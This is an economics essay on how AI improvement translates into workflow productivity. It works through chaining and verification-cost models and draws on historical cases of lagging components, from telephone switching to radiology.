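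Redesigning jobs can reduce how much a bottleneck limits output. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) studies how firms recombine the tasks that remain after automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he imagines a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a technical specialist handles quality assurance. If AI reads the images, the hospital could have one person both consult with physicians and oversee the AI, or it could have a clinician consult and a specialist oversee the AI. A specialist who does the hard task all day for many workflows will probably do it faster and better than a worker who does it once a month.

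AI can also relieve a bottleneck without automating the task that causes it. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models tools that change which tasks people can do with their existing skills. In the model, productivity is particularly sensitive to tasks with few workers, so tools that let more people do those tasks could be especially valuable.

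### Where tasks are not complements

Imas considers it quite plausible that tasks are complements in most real-world production, and gives everyday examples, such as a cook who skips part of a recipe. These examples are persuasive for a single product, but a job usually produces many. The steps of the analyst's sales report are complements, because one wrong figure can spoil the report. The report and her quarterly forecast have mostly separate value, since a bad report in March needn't affect the forecast. An AI system that can reliably produce only one of the two is still useful to her employer.

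Some human skills may not gain value as AI improves. Agrawal and Gans write that payoff judgment, the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, is "not necessarily a complement" to computers and AI. Gans and Goldfarb's result on pay therefore may not hold for every job that ends in a human decision.

When one task follows another, their times usually add, even if their quality multiplies. In the motor factory, one operator had been dipping circuit boards, soldering cables and checking finished motors, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, this stage took 160 to 176 seconds, so it could handle 81–99% more motors. But the whole process took about 3,197 seconds per motor, and the researchers estimated that overall production would rise by only about 5%. Even if the stage took no time at all, production would rise by only about 11%, because the other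 tasks would still take about nine-tenths of the original time, however well they were done.

To find out which rule fits a real job, researchers would need to see what happens to the other tasks when AI takes one over. Gans recommends recording how workers spend their time and how well they do their remaining tasks, both before and after adoption. If workers spend the freed time on those tasks and do them better, his focus mechanism is operating. If they use it to produce more reports of the same quality, the gain comes from quantity alone.

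## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden gain

A weak task can hold down a workflow's output while AI improves at everything around it. It is tempting to conclude that AI will suddenly become much more useful once it improves at that task too. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The tasks in a workflow are complements.
2. AI does some of these tasks much better than others.
3. The worst of them limits the output of the whole workflow, and nobody has a cheap way round it.
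4. AI gradually improves at that task until it passes some threshold.
5. The usefulness of AI for the whole workflow therefore jumps, meaning that it rises a lot compared with the improvement in AI that caused it.

There is strong evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. Whether the tasks are complements, and whether a person can cheaply take over the weak one, varies from job to job. Even when AI's abilities are uneven, the tasks are complements, and no person can cheaply take over the weak one, steady improvement in AI doesn't necessarily cause a sudden gain. In the earlier example of ten tasks whose qualities multiply, nine were at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.50. Each 0.01 added to the tenth task's quality raises output by about 0.009, whether the task starts at 0.50 or 0.90. The total gain is large, but it arrives in proportion to the improvement, with no threshold.

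Output accelerates if AI improves at all the tasks together, because errors compound. When ten steps must all succeed and each does so 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 11% of the time. That rises to 35% when each step succeeds 90% of the time, and to 90% when each succeeds 99% of the time. The increase is steep but smooth. A threshold appears only when somebody has to choose between different ways of doing the work.

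### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues at MIT, Yale and Microsoft, derives such thresholds from the time people spend checking AI's output. In the model, a workflow is a fixed sequence of steps that must all be done. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. She can also have AI do several consecutive steps, called an AI chain, and check only the final result. If AI fails at any step in the chain, she sees this at the end and reruns the chain until it succeeds.

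Something that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time is

time for a chain = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time she needs to prompt the AI and check its output once, and *q*ᵢ is AI's success rate on step *i*.

Suppose the retail analyst produces a short report by fetching the data, cleaning it, drawing the charts and drafting the text. Each step takes her 10 minutes by hand, and each AI attempt takes 8 minutes of her time, whether it covers one step or all four. If AI succeeds 30% of the time on every step, handing over a single step takes 8/0.3, or about 27 minutes, so she does everything by hand. At 60%, a single step still takes about 13 minutes and all four together take about 62, so she saves no time even though AI is twice as reliable. At 90%, all four together take about 12 minutes, compared with 40 by hand.

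| AI's success rate on every step | Best plan | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Everything by hand | 40 minutes |
| 0.60 | Everything by hand | 40 minutes |
| 0.70 | Two chains of two steps | 33 minutes |
| 0.75 | One chain of four steps | 25 minutes |
| 0.80 | One chain of four steps | 20 minutes |
| 0.90 | One chain of four steps | 12 minutes |

Suppose that AI's frontier is jagged, with a success rate of 0.9 on three of the steps but only 0.1 on the charts. A chain that included the charts would take 110 minutes. The analyst can instead finish the report in about 29 minutes by chaining the first two steps, drawing the charts herself and having AI draft the text. If AI then becomes as good at charts as at the other steps, the report takes 12 minutes. The improvement saves about 17 minutes, although the charts took her only 10. She also saves the time of one of her two checks, because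 she no longer has to interrupt the AI's work halfway.

None of this saving appears until AI's success rate on the charts reaches about 0.38. At that rate, handing over only the charts would take her 21 minutes, twice as long as drawing them by hand. Including them in the chain is still worthwhile because it avoids a separate check. So a firm may benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, as long as AI is good at the steps around it. In a numerical example from Demirer and colleagues, assigning each of three steps to either a person or AI, whichever is better at it, takes 35.4 units of time, while a single AI chain takes 15.6.

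The order of the steps also matters. If the charts came last, AI could do the other three steps in one chain, and the report would take 21 minutes instead of 29. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports a comparison between lecturers and tutors, whose tasks are similar. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI could do several steps in a row, while a tutor's constant exchanges with a student break the work up.

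The model assumes that the end of a long chain takes no longer to check than a single step. This assumption favors AI, because checking a finished report may in practice mean looking back at how the AI did the earlier steps. If every earlier step in a chain added 4 minutes to the check, the best plan at a success rate of 0.9 would be two chains of two steps. The report would take about 30 minutes, so AI would save 10 minutes instead of 28.

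### Errors that are not independent

Multiplying the success rates is correct only if failures at different steps are unrelated. Suppose success depends entirely on how the AI first interprets the request, so that an attempt either succeeds at all four steps or fails at all four. With a success rate of 0.6 per step, the chain then works 60% of the time instead of 13%, and it takes about 13 minutes instead of 62. AI would start to save time at a success rate of just 0.2. The period without gains would be much shorter, and multiplying the success rates would produce a far too pessimistic forecast.

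Failures can also repeat from one attempt to the next, which has the opposite effect. GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's longer tasks, whereas the chaining formula assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

Suppose AI always succeeds on some reports and always fails on others. The analyst should then try the chain once and do the report by hand if it fails. If the chain works for a share *p* of reports, her average time is 8 + 40(1 − *p*) minutes. When *p* is 0.66, the success rate of four independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, she averages 22 minutes instead of 12. Once AI handles enough reports to be worth trying, her average time falls linearly as that share grows, so there is no sudden gain.

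AI can also find and fix its own mistakes, such as a total in the draft that doesn't match the data. If it fixes half its errors before moving on, its success rate per step rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chain of four steps goes from not being worth using to halving the analyst's time. A modest ability to self-correct could therefore have a large effect on a long workflow. However, the systems in the Continual Learning Bench tests often kept early mistakes even after feedback, so AI can't be assumed to correct itself reliably.

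Unlike the worker in the model, real people miss some errors. Suppose the analyst fails to notice one bad report in five. With success rates of 0.9 per step, she would accept an AI report after 11 minutes on average instead of 12, because she would restart the chain less often. A firm that measured only her time would record an improvement, even though about one in ten of the reports she accepted would be wrong.

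### Looking for chains in current work

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They identified the tasks for which people already use AI from Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with its model Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

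The second set comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose members have documented the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order they carry them out. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. These records contain no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task if they could find a match.

If firms use chains, the steps done with AI should be next to each other. The average unbroken run of such steps was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the APQC processes. Both averages are higher than the researchers got by shuffling the steps at random, but averages this low mean that most runs are a single step. When the researchers kept only the O\*NET tasks that workers do frequently, the runs were clearly longer than chance would produce in only four of twelve versions of the test.

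A step should also be more likely to be done by AI if the steps next to it are. The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before or after. The difference fell to 4–6 points after adjustments for the type of occupation or activity, which is still substantial because people used AI for only about 13% of O\*NET tasks. Using AI for a task two places away made almost no difference after the same adjustments, as expected if chains are short.

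The third prediction is that firms use AI less where the steps it could do are scattered through the workflow. The researchers measured scatter with an index, which is the number of separate pieces of work divided by the number of steps. Adjacent steps that AI could do count as one piece because they can form a chain. If AI could do two steps in a five-step workflow, the index is 4/5 when those steps are adjacent and 1 when they are apart. Among APQC processes with the same share of suitable steps, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. In O\*NET the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

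Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only in the APQC data because only those data record the real order of the steps. This is plausible, but the APQC data are also the weaker source on AI use. After the matching, only 4% of the APQC steps count as done with AI.

The O\*NET results depend on how well a language model can reconstruct the order of someone's work. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the shuffled steps of 345 documented processes. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the full sequence in 24% of cases. Some of the processes have no true order, such as one that lists the options of acquiring, merging or selling a business, and this may have lowered the model's score. But the processes had a median of five steps, while an O\*NET occupation has about 21 tasks, so the model probably made more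 mistakes on the occupations. It may also have grouped tasks by subject, which could create clusters of AI use where no chain exists.

Even with better ordering, the data would show which tasks people use AI for but not when they check the results, so two neighbouring AI tasks could form a chain or be checked separately. The data also come from a single period, so they can show that AI use clusters, as the model predicts, but not that workflows improve suddenly when AI passes a threshold.

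### Learning from related tasks

*Workflows and Automation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, shows how gains can come late even without any saving on checks. In his model, people learn from related tasks, so automating only part of a job can make the rest harder.

Trammell gives the example of debugging in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. A language model that writes the code seems to save her half the day. But if she debugs unfamiliar code at half her usual speed, the debugging takes eight hours and she has saved nothing. Trammell cites a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin as finding "basically just that". If AI later takes over the debugging too, it saves all eight hours at once. Trammell infers that automating the second half of a job should matter much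 more than automating the first.

Learning that carries over between tasks could also explain why AI use clusters in neighbouring steps, since these are often related. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study steps that are related but far apart in the workflow, such as cleaning the data and checking the finished report. Unlike the chaining model, Trammell's model gives a reason to automate those two steps together.

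Trammell expects the effect to grow if machines also learn from experience. An AI system that can do two jobs, and apply what it learns in one to the other, would then add more than twice as much value as a system that can do only one.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to take a long time. In its simulations, AI learns each task partly from data on other tasks. When the tasks are complements, automation grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so about as much is automated between years 10 and 20 as between years 1 and 2. Stronger learning between tasks gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run pace. This result is compatible with Trammell's, because the last tasks in a job could be both the most valuable and the slowest to automate.

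### Jumps and bends

A mathematical objection to using the chaining model to explain sudden gains is that the firm's lowest possible cost never drops suddenly as AI improves. The cost of any fixed plan changes smoothly, and the firm always chooses the cheapest plan. It therefore switches at the point where two plans cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Only the rate at which the lowest cost changes shifts suddenly at that point.

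In the four-step example, the analyst starts using AI when its success rate reaches about 0.63. She switches from doing all four steps by hand to using AI for all four, but the report still takes 40 minutes. Statistics on AI use can therefore jump well before AI becomes much more useful.

The value of further improvement changes abruptly. Just below a success rate of 0.63, another percentage point on every step saves no time, while just above that rate it saves about 1.3 minutes. At about 0.71, the analyst merges her two chains into one. Both plans take 32 minutes there, but the saving from another percentage point doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 minutes. The saving then shrinks to about half a minute at 0.9. Demirer and colleagues prove that, in general, returns to better AI diminish while a plan stays the same and never fall when the firm changes plans.

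Gans finds something similar when firms move tasks between jobs. As technology changes smoothly, the content of jobs shifts roughly in proportion, but the money firms save by moving the boundaries between jobs is a second-order effect, so a change half as large brings about half the shift in tasks but only about a quarter of the saving. In his model, reorganisation is abrupt only when the number of jobs changes or when a machine has a standardised interface that lets it take over a task without the worker passing on the context.

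A rapid gain can still follow a bend. Whether the analyst's gain counts as a jump depends on how one measures AI's improvement. When AI's success rate on a step rises from 60% to 90%, the analyst finishes the report a little over three times as fast. That speedup looks out of proportion to the success rate, which becomes one and a half times as high, but not to the failure rate, which falls fourfold, from 40% to 10%.

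The gain would also take a while. If the success rates followed METR's curve and the time horizon doubled every four months, AI would need about eight months to get from 0.3 to 0.6 and another year to reach 0.9. The analyst would see no benefit for most of a year and then save a little more time each month. A particular step could improve much faster, because a new model sometimes succeeds consistently where the previous one consistently failed.

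### What makes value itself jump

A true jump requires something outside the smooth trade-off between plans, such as a minimum standard of quality. In the ten-task example, suppose a customer pays full price for a product of quality 0.80 or more and nothing for anything worse. Raising the weak task from 0.87 to 0.88 then turns a worthless product into a saleable one. The jump happens only if quality is nearly the same for every product. If quality varies, the share of products that the customer accepts will rise gradually.

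Some products have no value until they are complete. If a tax return needs ten forms, AI that fills in nine is worth little to a person who can't do the last one. Jobs are hard to divide as well. An employer whose analyst saves 17 minutes on a report may save nothing in wages until AI saves enough time to eliminate a whole position. The saved time still has value before then if the analyst has other useful work to do.

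The effort of changing a workflow can also delay the gain and then make it arrive all at once. Suppose it takes 240 minutes to set up the AI chain for the analyst's monthly report, and her employer wants to recover that time within two years. The chain then has to save 10 minutes a month, which it first does at a success rate of about 0.72. When the firm adopts it, the time per report immediately falls from 40 minutes to 30, but the first two years of savings only make up for the setup time. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the chaining paper, told Burnham that until firms reach the threshold, "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains". The short-run version of the model leaves out these adoption costs, so the firm can switch plans freely.

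Sales can jump when the price falls below the most that buyers will pay. If a freelancer charges a dollar a minute for the same four-step report, an improvement in AI's success rate from 0.71 to 0.73 lowers the price from about $31 to $28. Customers who would pay at most $30 will now buy the report. The freelancer could go from having no orders to having as many as they can handle, though each customer is at first only about $2 better off.

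Finally, AI improves in jumps because developers release models one at a time. If the analyst's current model succeeds 60% of the time on each step and its replacement 80%, her report goes from 40 minutes to 20 on the day of the release. Many small releases would save the same 20 minutes gradually. Some releases bring a very large improvement on one kind of task, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. If a workflow depended on that skill and AI was already good at the rest, that single release could have made the whole workflow automatable.

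## Four cases in which one weak task mattered

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a lagging part that holds back a growing technical system, and applied the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traces the phrase to a college lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun, where the French concentrated on removing a bulge that German troops had pushed into their line. His example from electric lighting is the filament in Edison's lamps, which wore out too quickly. Nobody could develop the whole system until Edison dealt with that problem.

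Hughes preferred his term "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid and too simple. His term compares a system to a military front, which is irregular along its whole length and keeps changing shape. A part of the system lags only in comparison with the parts ahead of it, so an inventor has to look at the whole system to find the problem. The term also implies that the rest of the system is advancing and that the lag attracts people who want to fix it.

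Hughes describes this attraction in *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, published in Invention & Technology. The inventor Elmer Sperry read the Patent Office's gazette to learn what other inventors were concentrating on. He began with arc lighting, where American patents rose from eight in 1878 to 62 in 1882. In the 1880s, alternating-current power systems lacked a suitable motor, and inventors in America, Germany and Sweden patented one at almost the same time.

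Concentrated effort doesn't guarantee quick results, though. In October 1878 Edison announced that he had solved the major problems of electric lighting, but solving them took at least another year. He also promised to light downtown New York with 500,000 bulbs. Four years later his system supplied 12,843, less than 3% of that.

Ethan Mollick applied Hughes's idea to AI in December 2025, in One Useful Thing. He argues that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. A single weakness can make AI look incapable of a whole kind of work, and when a company fixes that weakness, the work suddenly becomes possible. Mollick calls these events "lurches" and expects many more of them. One of his examples is AI's mathematical ability, which improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. He advises people who want to know where AI is heading to watch bottlenecks instead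 of benchmarks.

Mollick contrasts his view with that of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects general progress to overcome the unevenness. On this view, an AI system could be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still run one better than any person. If Pueyo is right, weak tasks will disappear without anyone working on them specifically. Mollick doubts this, because some gaps, such as poor memory, may be hard to close.

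Even if companies fix weak tasks quickly, usage or output jumps only when other conditions are also met, such as customers insisting on a minimum standard. The history of telephones, slide decks, programming and radiology gives some idea of how often those conditions are met.

### Telephone switching

In early telephone exchanges, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, a task known as switching. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine for it in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) investigates why the replacement took nearly 90 years.

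Switching calls by hand was a bottleneck. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. In a large city, one operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to another, who completed the call. As the network grew, service became slower and less accurate, and the number of operators AT&T needed rose faster than the number of subscribers. In the 1920 census, operators made up 65% of telephone workers with a known occupation. According to an internal memorandum from 1930, AT&T would need most of the young women in its hiring pool within a few years if growth continued.

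AT&T tested the machines in the early 1900s and found neither significant savings nor better service. The machines did not match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. AT&T then recommended them for large cities and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

The rest of the business also depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers whose connections failed. Callers asked for a number by giving the name of an exchange and four digits, but they couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character prefix for the exchange. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. Preparing an exchange typically took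 two to three years.

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with many others. In their model, each of a firm's activities combines the integral task with a task specific to that activity. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by *α*/2. Doing both by hand or both by machine also lowers the cost by *β*, because the two tasks then fit together.

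For example, suppose an activity costs 1 before any of these savings, *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. If the firm does everything by hand, the activity costs 0.85. If it automates only the integral task, the cost rises to 0.90, because the poor fit costs more than the machine saves. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. A firm can therefore be right to reject a machine that does its own task more cheaply. The firm gains only if it changes everything else too, and the savings must then cover the cost of all the new equipment.

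Exchanges switched over abruptly, because most of the cities that adopted dialling before 1940 were small enough for the whole population to start on the same day. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches from newspaper reports and company records, then used census data from 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone employment before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the number of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers grew. The census is taken only every ten years, so it can't show how quickly the workforce adjusted.

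AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The fall in these cities was smaller, partly because operators still handled work that dialling did not replace, such as long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. The remaining operators were older on average, which suggests this work needed more experience.

Across the country, adoption was slow. The share of Bell telephones with a dial reached 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchanges followed over nearly four decades. By 1940 the largest cities were far ahead:

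| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

If the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections, the saving from a machine grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 50,000 subscribers would then save 625 times as much as a town with 2,000, despite being only 25 times as large. The same machine could therefore be an excellent investment in Chicago but a poor one on Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 inhabitants and the last manual exchange.

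Other explanations account for less of the delay. The Depression and wartime copper restrictions slowed installation, but only for some years. AT&T was a monopoly. Regulators limited its profits, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs, but they also let it earn a return on capital, which encouraged it to buy machines. State-owned telephone services were no faster. Britain took 64 years to get from its first automatic exchange to its last manual one, and Australia took 79. AT&T complained that operators were scarce, but cities where more young women already had jobs did not automate earlier.

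The 90-year delay is weaker evidence for the power of interdependence than it appears, because the machines were also worse than people for roughly the first 30 years, and small markets explain much of the next 60. A few independent companies adopted Strowger's system early, especially in rural areas where they struggled to staff an exchange around the clock. They presumably had less to rearrange than AT&T. Automating the weak task released value slowly for AT&T as a whole, through thousands of local jumps over six decades.

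### Slide decks

Mollick's main example of a lurch is the slide presentation. Until late 2025, AI companies mostly had their models write code that built a PowerPoint file. When Mollick gave Claude his book and asked for a summary in slides, the content was good, but the slides could include only what the code could draw. He then tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. It drew each slide as a single picture, in styles ranging from hand-drawn notes to 1980s punk.

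This method needs an image model that can put readable text in its images. Google released one, Nano Banana Pro, on 20 November 2025. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* calls it the best model for creating images with correctly rendered, legible text. After a few days of early access, Willison (2025) described it on his blog as "astonishingly capable". The Decoder reported that it was the first model that could turn highly detailed prompts into precise images with a lot of text, and that NotebookLM's new slide generator ran on it.

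The technology already handled the other tasks better than it had at AT&T. Mollick writes that models had been able to digest sources and plan a presentation for more than a year, and that invented facts were very rare in his decks. His tests show what the tool could do for one skilled user, and he didn't measure an error rate. Still, the case fits Hughes's description well, with one poor component, several good ones and a rapid improvement after the fix. Google also avoided the weak task instead of improving it, since a slide drawn as a picture doesn't need code.

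The next constraint was editing, because a picture of a slide is hard to change and at launch NotebookLM delivered decks only as PDF files. Google (2026) announced PowerPoint export and slide revisions on 20 March, four months after launch. Even then, according to Google's *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM*, users could change a slide's text, layout or visuals but couldn't add or remove slides. Each round of revisions produced a new deck and counted towards a quota.

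According to the same help page, revisions did not take the user's sources into account. This kept corrections awkward even though producing the first draft had become fast. Suppose the retail analyst turned her monthly report into slides and then noticed that one sales figure included returned goods. She could ask for a correction, but she would have to supply the right number herself and check that it appeared correctly.

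By 30 June 2026, Google's Gemini model could create a presentation of several slides in Google Slides, the company's ordinary presentation program, and users could edit or approve an outline first (Google, 2026). In October, Google added a similar step to NotebookLM, by then renamed Gemini Notebook, that let users reorder slides before the tool drew them (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini Notebook adds review step before rendering slides and videos*). These changes suggest that the main difficulty had moved from drawing slides to controlling what went on them.

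It is much harder to show that people made or used more presentations as a result. Vorel and Bin Shafqat (2025), in *8 ways to make the most out of Slide Decks in NotebookLM*, reported in December that Google had brought slide decks to its mobile app and to more users, but did not say how many decks people made. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in 2026 that people had generated more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana, but that total includes every kind of picture and does not measure how many slides people made.

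Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Gemini app grew from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in one quarter, a rise of 15%. Google launched Nano Banana Pro that quarter, but most of the new users may never have wanted a presentation. Google had also released Gemini 3, its most advanced model at the time, and its chief executive credited that model with helping growth.

NotebookLM's own traffic would be more informative. According to Aigazine, which cites the analytics firm Similarweb, monthly visits rose from about 30 million in January 2025 to more than 110 million in November. Nearly all of this growth came before the slide generator existed. Visits grew by about 14% a month, fast enough to double in a little over five months. So even if traffic had doubled again by the following spring, the slide generator might not have been the cause.

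The slide case therefore suggests that what AI could do jumped, and that a new bottleneck appeared within days. It is unknown whether use also jumped. Better evidence would be the number of decks people made each week, how many they exported, and whether exports rose sharply when PowerPoint files became available in March.

### Programming agents

Programming has changed far more visibly than presentations. Lee wrote in November 2026 that AI agents had revolutionised the profession over the previous 18 months. Programmers increasingly describe the code they want and have an agent write it.

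An agent has to find the relevant files, change them, run the program, notice what went wrong and try again. Lee attributes the progress to how closely training resembles real programming, which would improve many of these steps together. He doesn't say that fixing one step released the others.

The measurements described earlier also look more like steady improvement than the sharper jump one would expect if a single missing skill had been holding agents back. Time horizons on software tasks had been doubling for years before agents became popular, and OpenAI's agents improved about equally on the company's shorter and longer research tasks.

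Steady improvement can still change people's behaviour quite suddenly. Suppose a task takes a programmer two hours by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. On METR's curve, the best model of March 2025 would succeed at about 35% of such tasks, so trying the agent first would take 123 minutes on average, slightly longer than working by hand. The best model nine months later would succeed at about 68%, and the average would fall to 83 minutes. In this example, using an agent goes from wasting a few minutes per task to saving more than half an hour in under a year, although no particular weakness disappeared. METR's estimates are uncertain and its tasks are tidier than most real work, so the date when agents began to save time could be quite different.

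In February 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that the company's coding product Antigravity had more than 1.5 million weekly users just over two months after its launch. A new product's user numbers can only rise from zero. Some of those people had probably moved from another company's coding agent, and others may have been trying the product out. The figure shows strong interest in agents in early 2026, but it can't show a break in the trend because there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

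Pichai also reported that revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had grown by nearly 400% in a year. This figure covers products ranging from customer service to image generation, so it is weak evidence about programming. Lower prices may also have contributed to the growth. Pichai said Google had cut the cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025, and if a company passes on such savings, customers will use a model more even if its abilities stay the same.

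None of these numbers measures productivity. A company could pay for many agents and produce more code without delivering more working software. To measure productivity, researchers would need to compare how long similar projects take with and without agents, including time spent reviewing and repairing the code. The result isn't obvious in advance, since in an experiment that Trammell cites, AI help with writing code saved people no time overall.

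Lee finds the wider effects surprisingly modest. Software companies have not had the mass unemployment that many expected once models could program as well as people. Perhaps other parts of the job, such as deciding what to build, now limit output. Cheaper software may also have increased demand, or companies may be slow to reorganise. Employment figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

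The case also raises a problem for Mollick's account, in which developers direct their effort at the part that lags furthest behind. Programming was already one of AI's strongest areas, yet OpenAI prioritized it to the detriment of its model's writing. That looks more like investing in a profitable strength than fixing a weakness. The best explanation for the rise of programming agents is that they improved steadily, with heavy investment, until many people found them worth using.

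### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected software to surpass them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Specialised programs have since become good at detecting many conditions on particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still want radiologists.

The simplest explanation is that AI still isn't good enough at reading scans. Mollick wrote in December 2025 that the vision of language models was too poor at medical imaging for them to replace doctors. He was describing general models, not programs that specialise in one kind of scan. A specialised program may be excellent at finding a collapsed lung but unable to detect a broken rib in the same image. A hospital would need both abilities to replace its radiologists, so "reading scans" may itself be several tasks with a jagged frontier.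 Mollick's statement is a year old, and general models may have improved since.

Another possibility is that the bottleneck has moved to the rest of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the result. If software reads the images but a person must do the rest, the hospital still needs a radiologist.

Demand for scans may also have grown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and software halves it. Each patient then takes 80% as much of the radiologist's time as before, so the same staff can handle 25% more patients. If the number of patients grows by 5% a year, it will exceed that capacity in less than five years, and the hospital will have to hire again. Radiologists could therefore stay in demand even if the software worked well and no new bottleneck had appeared.

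Each explanation predicts a different result inside a hospital. If the software is too weak, radiologists will spend almost as long reading each scan as before. If other tasks have become the bottleneck, reading time will fall but each radiologist will see few more patients. If demand is growing, reading time will fall and each radiologist will see many more. The study of AT&T compared the workforce in each city before and after a dated change. Hospitals also adopt software on different dates, so researchers could make a similar comparison.

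Job vacancies and salaries are much weaker evidence, because all three explanations are compatible with high demand. Radiology shows that progress on a job's best-known task doesn't necessarily reduce the need for people in that job. It is a plausible example of a new bottleneck replacing an old one, but continued hiring doesn't prove it.

### Naming the weak task in advance

After AI improves at a kind of work, people can nearly always find a component that got better shortly beforehand and call it the bottleneck. If the work had not improved, they could say that another bottleneck remained. An explanation that fits both results does not help predict the next one. Mollick wrote about slides after seeing Nano Banana Pro produce them, so his example illustrates his thesis but does not test it.

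A proper test requires naming the weak task before anyone fixes it and predicting which measure of use or output will rise, by roughly how much and how soon. For slides, somebody could have predicted in mid-2025 that legible text in images would double the number of presentations people made with AI within six months. The prediction could then have failed, either because the number didn't rise or because it rose before the new model arrived.

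AT&T's engineers identified manual switching in advance as the obstacle to growth, and machines eventually replaced it. Forecasts of what would follow were less accurate. Feigenbaum and Gross recount that in 1940 a witness told Congress that telephone service might be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years, but the last manual exchange remained in service for another 38 years. An employer or telephone operator who had planned around that forecast would have made a serious mistake.

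Hughes named some reverse salients of his own time in his interview with American Heritage. One was the shortage of software for Apple's Macintosh computer, which software companies later fixed. Another was the disposal of waste from nuclear power plants, and four decades later the United States still has no permanent repository for its spent nuclear fuel. Both problems were obvious and important, so knowing that a problem holds a system back is not enough to predict when or whether someone will solve it.

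In December 2025 Mollick also asked whether the next bottleneck would be memory, learning in real time or acting in the physical world. A year later, models learn only modestly more from repeated practice at an unfamiliar board game than they did in the summer of 2026, and robots still fail at most household tasks. Neither result rules out a sudden jump in ability, since he gave no dates and warned that it would come with little notice. To turn his suggestion about memory into a forecast, someone would have to choose a job that AI does well apart from remembering things, such as keeping one company's accounts, and then, before the next improvement, record how much of it people still do.

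## Limits that lie outside the model

A workflow can stall even when the AI does its part perfectly. Somebody may have to check the output, a regulator may have to allow it, or a colleague may have to answer an email first. Mollick's candidates for the next bottleneck don't include these delays, because they are all things AI does badly.

### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling as computing gets cheaper. Verification takes human time, so its cost falls much less, and checking the work gradually replaces doing it as the limit on output.

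Suppose three tasks each take an expert 60 minutes. AI does any of them for almost nothing but gets 5% wrong. An undetected error costs the equivalent of 100 minutes in a newsletter illustration, 200 in a summary of customer comments and 5,000 in advice on a merger contract. Leaving aside the time for corrections, the expected costs in minutes are:

| Task | Expert does it | AI does it, expert checks | AI does it, nobody checks |
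|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter illustration | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| Summary of comments | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Contract advice | 60 | 90 | 250 |

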